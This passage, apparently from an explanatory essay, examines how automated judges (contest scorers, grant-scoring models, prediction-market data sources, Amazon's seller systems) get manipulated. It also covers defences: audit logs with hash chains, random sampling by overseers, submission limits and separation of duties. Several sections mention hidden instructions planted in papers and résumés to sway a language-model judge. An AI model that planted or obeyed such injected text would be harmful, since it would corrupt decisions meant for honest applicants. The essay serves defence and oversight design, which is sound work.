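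| Hidden instructions in research papers | Authors | Submission | A publication | Journalists and a researcher | One author announced a withdrawal |
| Connecticut lawsuit | The plaintiff | Submission | Damages or a court order | Somebody at the court | The judge imposed a sanction |
| Paris temperature bets | Holders of long-shot bets | Data source | At least $35,000 | Weather enthusiasts and Météo-France | Results stood, and prosecutors are investigating |
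| "Earrings" on Spotify | Unknown | Data source | Unknown | Spotify | Spotify removed streams |
| Five-minute Bitcoin bets | 821 suspected wallets | Data source | $8.2 million in two months | Researchers | Polymarket changed the settlement rule |
| Ukraine minerals bet | People who bet on Yes | People | $7 million | Unclear | The bets settled as Yes |
| Llama 4 on Arena | Meta | Submission | Publicity | Users | Arena changed its rules |
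| Kaiser Permanente | Kaiser (alleged) | Data source | About $1 billion (alleged) | Whistleblowers | $556 million settlement |
| The Villages | The medical group and insurers | Data source | $361 million | The group's own audit | $541.5 million settlement |
| PetFinder contest | The winning team | The judge's secret answers | $10,000 | A volunteer | Kaggle disqualified the team |
| Amazon Marketplace | Sellers and their consultants | People | Over $100 million in sales | Amazon, at least in part | Courts sentenced five people |
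| Albanian IT tenders | Favoured companies (alleged) | People | Contracts worth tens of millions of euros | Unclear | Prosecutors are investigating |

The table omits AI safety tests because nobody has published proof that a developer distorted one to release a model. The sums measure different things, such as a bettor's profit, a contest prize and the total sales of a group of merchants, so they show only the rough scale of each case.

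The organisation that ran the judge clearly noticed the problem itself in only two cases, the Connecticut lawsuit and Amazon. In the other cases, the problem was usually noticed by outsiders, by the owner of the data source or by somebody inside the judged organisation. These cases probably overstate how much operators miss, because manipulation that they catch in routine checks rarely makes the news.

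The cases differ in how long the evidence lasted. The false heat in Paris was gone within half an hour, but hidden text stays in a résumé as long as somebody keeps the file.

Manipulation pays when *pG* − *c* > *qL*. Access control mainly lowers *p*, the chance of success, and raises *c*, the cost of trying. Independent oversight raises *q*, the chance of being caught, and overseers with the power to reverse a result can also take back the gain *G*. An audit log has little effect on a manipulator until somebody is likely to read it. It then raises *q*, and the proof it contains makes the penalty *L* easier to impose.

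### What an audit log should contain

For a city that awards energy grants by computer, a useful log would contain:

- each firm's plan exactly as the firm uploaded it
- the electricity readings, with the time and the meter they came from
- the version of the program or model, with its weights, rubric and prompt
- the score and any reasons the judge produced
- every change to the weights, every manual override and the name of the person responsible

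The original file matters because extracted text would include a hidden instruction but not show that it was white on a white page. The record of changes matters most in cases of capture. A contractor may be authorized to change the weights, but an investigator will want to know if he did so two days before a friend's firm applied.

The log also needs protection from the people who keep it. A common method uses a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short number called a hash. With a good modern function, changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. The software chains the records together by calculating each hash from the new record and the previous hash:

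*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r*ₙ is record number *n*, *h*ₙ is its hash and *H* is the hash function. Suppose an official secretly changes the bakery's score in record 400 of a 1,000-record log. The stored hash for record 400 no longer matches. If he replaces that hash, the one for record 401 no longer matches, and so on through record 1,000.

An official with full control of the log could recalculate all 601 hashes in less than a second. The city therefore has to give its latest hash regularly to someone the official cannot influence, such as a state auditor. If the auditor holds the original hash of record 500, the hash of that record in the rewritten log will not match it.

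A hash chain exposes a change to a record but doesn't recover the original, so the city also needs a separate copy. The chain cannot reveal changes made before a record entered it, or that somebody left a record out. If the city gave each applicant a receipt with the record's number and hash, a firm whose application disappeared could prove that the application had existed.

An audit log cannot show that an input was true. A perfect log of the Paris bets would have preserved the suspect reading and proved that nobody at Polymarket had altered it. A log that also stores readings from nearby stations lets investigators compare the suspect reading with them.

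Logs can also threaten privacy because they may contain medical records or job applications. If the chain uses hashes of the files and the city stores the files separately, the city can delete a file without breaking the chain, but nobody can then re-examine that case.

### The EU's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, under the record-keeping rule reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*.

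The EU originally planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a law that took effect on 27 July, postponed most of them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, according to National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

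Software that screens job applicants therefore has more than a year before the logging rules apply to it. Six months may also be too short a time to keep records, because some manipulation takes much longer to discover. Medicare's auditors, for example, are only now finishing their work on payments from 2018. The law requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so some providers may have to keep their logs longer.

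Technical records also miss much of what people do with a judge's output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear responsibilities or from oversight that nobody exercises. If an official approves 300 scores an hour, a log of only her approvals will look like evidence of careful supervision. A log that also recorded how long she spent on each case and whether she opened the file would be more accurate.

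### How stored code exposed a contest winner

Kaggle, a Google subsidiary, runs data science contests in which software scores each entry against secret answers. One contest asked teams to predict how quickly pets listed on PetFinder.my, a Malaysian adoption site, would find homes. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that a team called BestPetting won the $10,000 top prize with a score of 0.912 out of 1. The team had obtained the secret answers, probably from Kaggle or PetFinder.my, and hidden them in its program. The program used only some of them so that the score would look realistic.

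Nine months later, Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, found the answers in BestPetting's code while helping PetFinder.my put the winning programs to use. He calculated that without them the team would have scored about 0.43 and finished around 100th. Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered most responsible. That member also lost his job at a software company and said he would return the prize money.

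The stored code served as an audit log and provided proof that the score alone could not. But the discovery depended on luck. PetFinder.my wanted to use the code, and Minixhofer believes he was the only volunteer who kept working on it. A sponsor that wanted only publicity might never have read the code.

Minixhofer argues that Kaggle should require winners to publish their code. Contest rules require an open-source licence but do not oblige a team to publish its code. Publication would raise *q* by letting every losing team check the code for cheating. It would also let competitors copy honest methods, which might discourage some good teams from entering.

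The banned member said he wanted ranking points rather than money. If so, the $10,000 prize understates *G*, and an organiser who checks only contests with large prizes would overlook part of the incentive.

### Who should check, and what they need

The party being judged should not choose or pay the overseer. The Gujarat audit reform addressed this conflict of interest. If the operator also benefits from inflated scores, a third party should choose and pay the overseer. A state auditor could do this for the city's grants.

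The overseer should redo some decisions from the original evidence, without warning. Reading the city's log may be enough to find a hidden instruction, but finding a false meter reading requires a visit to the bakery. The overseer also needs the power to stop or reverse a payment. In Paris, many people knew within weeks that the temperature readings were suspect, but the bets still stood.

Suppose 1,000 firms apply for the grant and 1% of them, or ten, manipulate the judge. An overseer examines *n* applications at random and always recognises manipulation. Each manipulated application has a probability of 1 − *n*/1,000 of staying out of the sample, so the chance that the overseer misses all ten is about

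(1 − *n*/1,000)¹⁰

With 260 checks, the chance of finding none is 0.74¹⁰, or about 4.9%, so the overseer has a 95% chance of finding at least one. An exact calculation shows that 258 checks are enough.

This sample will probably reveal that the city has a problem, but each manipulator has only a 26% chance of being caught. Deterrence depends on this individual chance, *q*. It is high enough to deter the bakery, whose threshold was 19%, but far too low to deter the million-dollar bidder, whose threshold was about 91% even if the city took back the money. The overseer should therefore check nearly all of the largest awards and sample the smaller ones.

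As the number of applications grows, a fixed number of random checks can still find cheating but deters it less. If 100,000 firms apply and 1% cheat, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one cheat, but each cheat has only a 0.3% chance of being caught.

The result also weakens if the overseer recognises only half of the manipulated applications it examines. A 95% chance of finding at least one then requires about 520 checks. With 260 checks, *q* falls to 13%, which is too low to deter the bakery.

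A random check can partly pay for itself. If manipulation works half the time, five of the ten cheats receive $20,000 each. Each check saves an average of $100, so 260 checks save $26,000. If a check costs more than $100, the city can justify the extra cost only if the checks deter enough cheating.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare manipulation that a computer can easily detect. If one résumé in 1,400 contains an instruction to a model, an employer would have to read about 4,200 randomly chosen résumés for a 95% chance of finding one. Scanning every résumé for hidden text takes very little computing time.

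*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to divide a limited audit budget. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data private. The operator cannot inspect that data, so it rewards the organisations according to measured results, which they may be able to raise without making the model more useful. The researchers give a method for choosing whom to audit and prove that it achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, about 63%, of what the best possible choice would. A city could direct more checks to firms with the most opportunity to manipulate their scores, but it should still check some others at random so that no firm can assume it will escape a check.

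Kim and colleagues also warn that penalties can be too strict as well as too weak, because excessive ones discourage honest cooperation. For example, a small bakery might not apply for a grant if an innocent mistake could ruin the business. Their evidence comes from mathematics, simulations and an experiment with pictures of clothing, so any real programme would need to re-estimate their thresholds.

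### Limits on outsiders

Access control limits who may see, query, change or submit to the judge, and how often. Limiting submissions is most useful against trial and error. Suppose each new trick has a 5% chance of working and the applicant learns the result at once. Fifty attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, but three give only 14%. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) showed that repeated scored submissions can also leak a contest's hidden answers.

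A limit of three submissions does little if one person can open seventeen accounts. Identity checks prevent this, but they cost money and exclude some honest people who lack the right documents. The limit also affects firms that misread the form and need another attempt. The city could let everyone correct factual mistakes freely but reveal the score only once.

Submission limits would not have stopped BestPetting, because the team got the answers elsewhere. A contest to predict future adoptions would have had no answers to steal, but the organisers would have had to wait months to name a winner.

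### Bribes at Amazon

Software helps determine which products customers find on Amazon Marketplace, and Amazon can suspend the merchants who sell there. In September 2020, US prosecutors charged six people over a scheme to bribe Amazon employees and contractors. According to *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020), consultants for merchants paid more than $100,000 to at least ten insiders.

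The indictment alleged that the insiders restored suspended sellers and products, including electronics that Amazon had flagged as flammable. They also suspended competitors and passed on confidential procedures and details of Amazon's algorithms. The restored products and merchants earned more than $100 million in sales. Even at a 1% profit margin, the merchants would have made about ten times what the consultants paid in bribes.

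According to an earlier IRS release, Amazon had fired several of one consultant's contacts in India by late 2018, and he then left the scheme. Others seem to have carried on, since prosecutors said the scheme lasted more than three years. Amazon (2020) said it supported the investigation.

By September 2023, all five defendants based in the United States had been sentenced, and the sixth, in India, was still a fugitive. The IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023) lists prison terms of 10, 18 and 20 months for three of the five and probation with home confinement for the other two. Their fines and one forfeiture totaled $274,000, excluding unpaid taxes. This is small compared with the sales, so prison was probably the larger part of *L*.

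The insiders already had permission to enter Amazon's systems, so controls against outsiders did not stop them. According to the indictment, some of them approved sellers' appeals that they had helped write. Separation of duties, which means dividing a decision between people, could have made that harder. For example, one employee might recommend reinstating a seller, and another, chosen at random, might approve it.

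Suppose each employee has a 50% chance of accepting a bribe and a 20% chance of reporting the offer. If a briber needs two employees instead of one and asks both, his chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, his risk of being reported rises from 20% to 36%, and the bribes cost twice as much. These figures assume the two employees act independently, but the indictment alleges that one former Amazon worker recruited his old colleagues, and he may have known whom to ask. Separation of duties also slows honest decisions and requires more staff.

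### The agency behind Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement and promised that tenders would become completely free of corruption. In a speech to parliament, the avatar claimed to have no relatives to favour and no friends to reward with contracts, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026).

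AKSHI, the government's information technology agency, developed and operates Diella. Prosecutors accuse its then director and her deputy of rigging tenders for a criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports alleged kickbacks, including cash in wine boxes, and says authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. As of August 2026, prosecutors had brought preliminary charges but not indicted anyone.

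The former director was still under investigation on 3 November. Albania's High Court had replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a duty to report to the police twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

There is no public evidence that anyone manipulated Diella. Its development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reported in September 2026 that Diella's role in procurement was still under development. The case does show why using a machine with no personal ties is not enough to prevent corruption.

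Prosecutors suspect that the accused officials helped favour companies through unlawful tender criteria, according to Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave*. An automated judge given such criteria could apply them perfectly and still choose the favoured company every time. If Diella ever evaluates tenders, the people who write the criteria should not also run the system or benefit from the contracts. The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable, but it has not fully explained how Diella will oversee tenders.

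### Secrecy or disclosure

Operators often refuse to explain how their automated judges work because people might game the systems. The US tax authority, for example, keeps secret the formula that helps choose which tax returns to audit and the score each return gets. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that disclosure enables harmful gaming less often than operators claim.

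The two law professors say that such gaming happens only when a measure is loosely connected to what the operator wants, people can practically change it, and the change leads to worse decisions. Course certificates in the city's grant programme meet all three conditions. A firm's age does not, because the firm cannot change it, so the city can safely publish how much age counts. Publishing the points for electricity savings may even help, because a firm that really saves more energy deserves a higher score.

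Cofone and Strandburg add that complex formulas are often hard to game even when people know something about them. They also point out that operators have their own interests and may prefer to keep a poor measure secret rather than spend money on a better one.

Their argument is strongest when the judge uses information that applicants cannot easily falsify, and they assume that people can rarely tamper with the data directly. That assumption fails for several cases in the table, because a Medicare insurer reports its own members' diagnoses and a weather sensor may stand where a stranger can reach it. Complexity also protects a language-model judge less, because an applicant can use trial and error to find a text that works without understanding why it does.

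Secrecy also has a weakness, as the Amazon case shows. Merchants who paid bribes for confidential procedures could learn rules that honest competitors did not know, an advantage that would have been smaller if the rules had been public.

The city could publish its criteria, the passing mark and the reasons for each decision, but keep the exact prompt and the choice of firms to inspect secret. The overseer would have access to all of it. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend combining public and private tests.

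The city could also publish a hash of its secret prompt before applications open and release the prompt itself after the last payment. Anyone could then check that officials had not changed the prompt partway through to favour a particular firm. The city would need a new prompt for the next round, because applicants could practise on the old one.

### Appeals, delayed payment and lower stakes

Stricter defences make appeals more important. In the earlier example, a filter wrongly rejected 317 honest firms. If they all appealed and each appeal took an official two hours, the city would need 634 hours of staff time, or about four months of full-time work for one person.

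Appeals also give a manipulator another chance. If a hidden instruction works 27% of the time and 10% of the failures succeed on appeal, its overall success rate, *p*, rises to about 34%. Because only losers appeal, the process corrects wrongful rejections but doesn't review awards won by cheating. Letting competitors challenge an award would help, since they have a reason to expose a dishonest winner.

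Such challenges need protection from pressure. According to IntelliNews, Albanian prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. There would be less to gain from intimidating complainants if an overseer could continue an appeal after they withdrew it.

Delaying payment makes it easier to deny a cheat the money, because the city still holds it. The right delay depends on how long it takes to discover cheating, which ranged from one evening in Paris to nine months for the PetFinder contest. A three-month delay would cost an honest firm that borrows at 10% a year about $500 on a $20,000 grant. Holding back only a tenth of the grant would cut that cost to $50, but would leave the city with only $2,000 to withhold if it discovered cheating.

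A delay has less effect on anonymous manipulators, who may face almost no penalty beyond losing their gain. The second Paris bet cost $119 and paid out $21,517. If tampering was sure to work and cost nothing else, the platform would have had to catch more than 99% of attempts to make them unprofitable. Operators have to make the source harder to reach or reduce the potential gain when attacks are cheap and nobody can identify the attackers.

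They can reduce the gain from cheating by replacing a single passing mark with payments that rise with the score. If the city pays the full $20,000 at 70 points, a firm with 69 points has $20,000 to gain from one more. If the city instead pays $800 for each point between 60 and 85, that firm gains only $800 from one more point. But firms that would have passed comfortably under the old rule now have a small reason to cheat, so the city may get more attempts, each for a smaller gain.

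Cutting the whole grant is simpler, but it can discourage honest work. If the city halved the grant to $10,000, the money would no longer cover the bakery's $15,000 insulation, so the bakery would have no reason to insulate its ovens for the grant. Tampering would still be worth $4,500 before any penalty. To remove the bakery's reason to cheat, the city would have to catch 9% of tamperers, the same share as when the full grant made insulation worthwhile.
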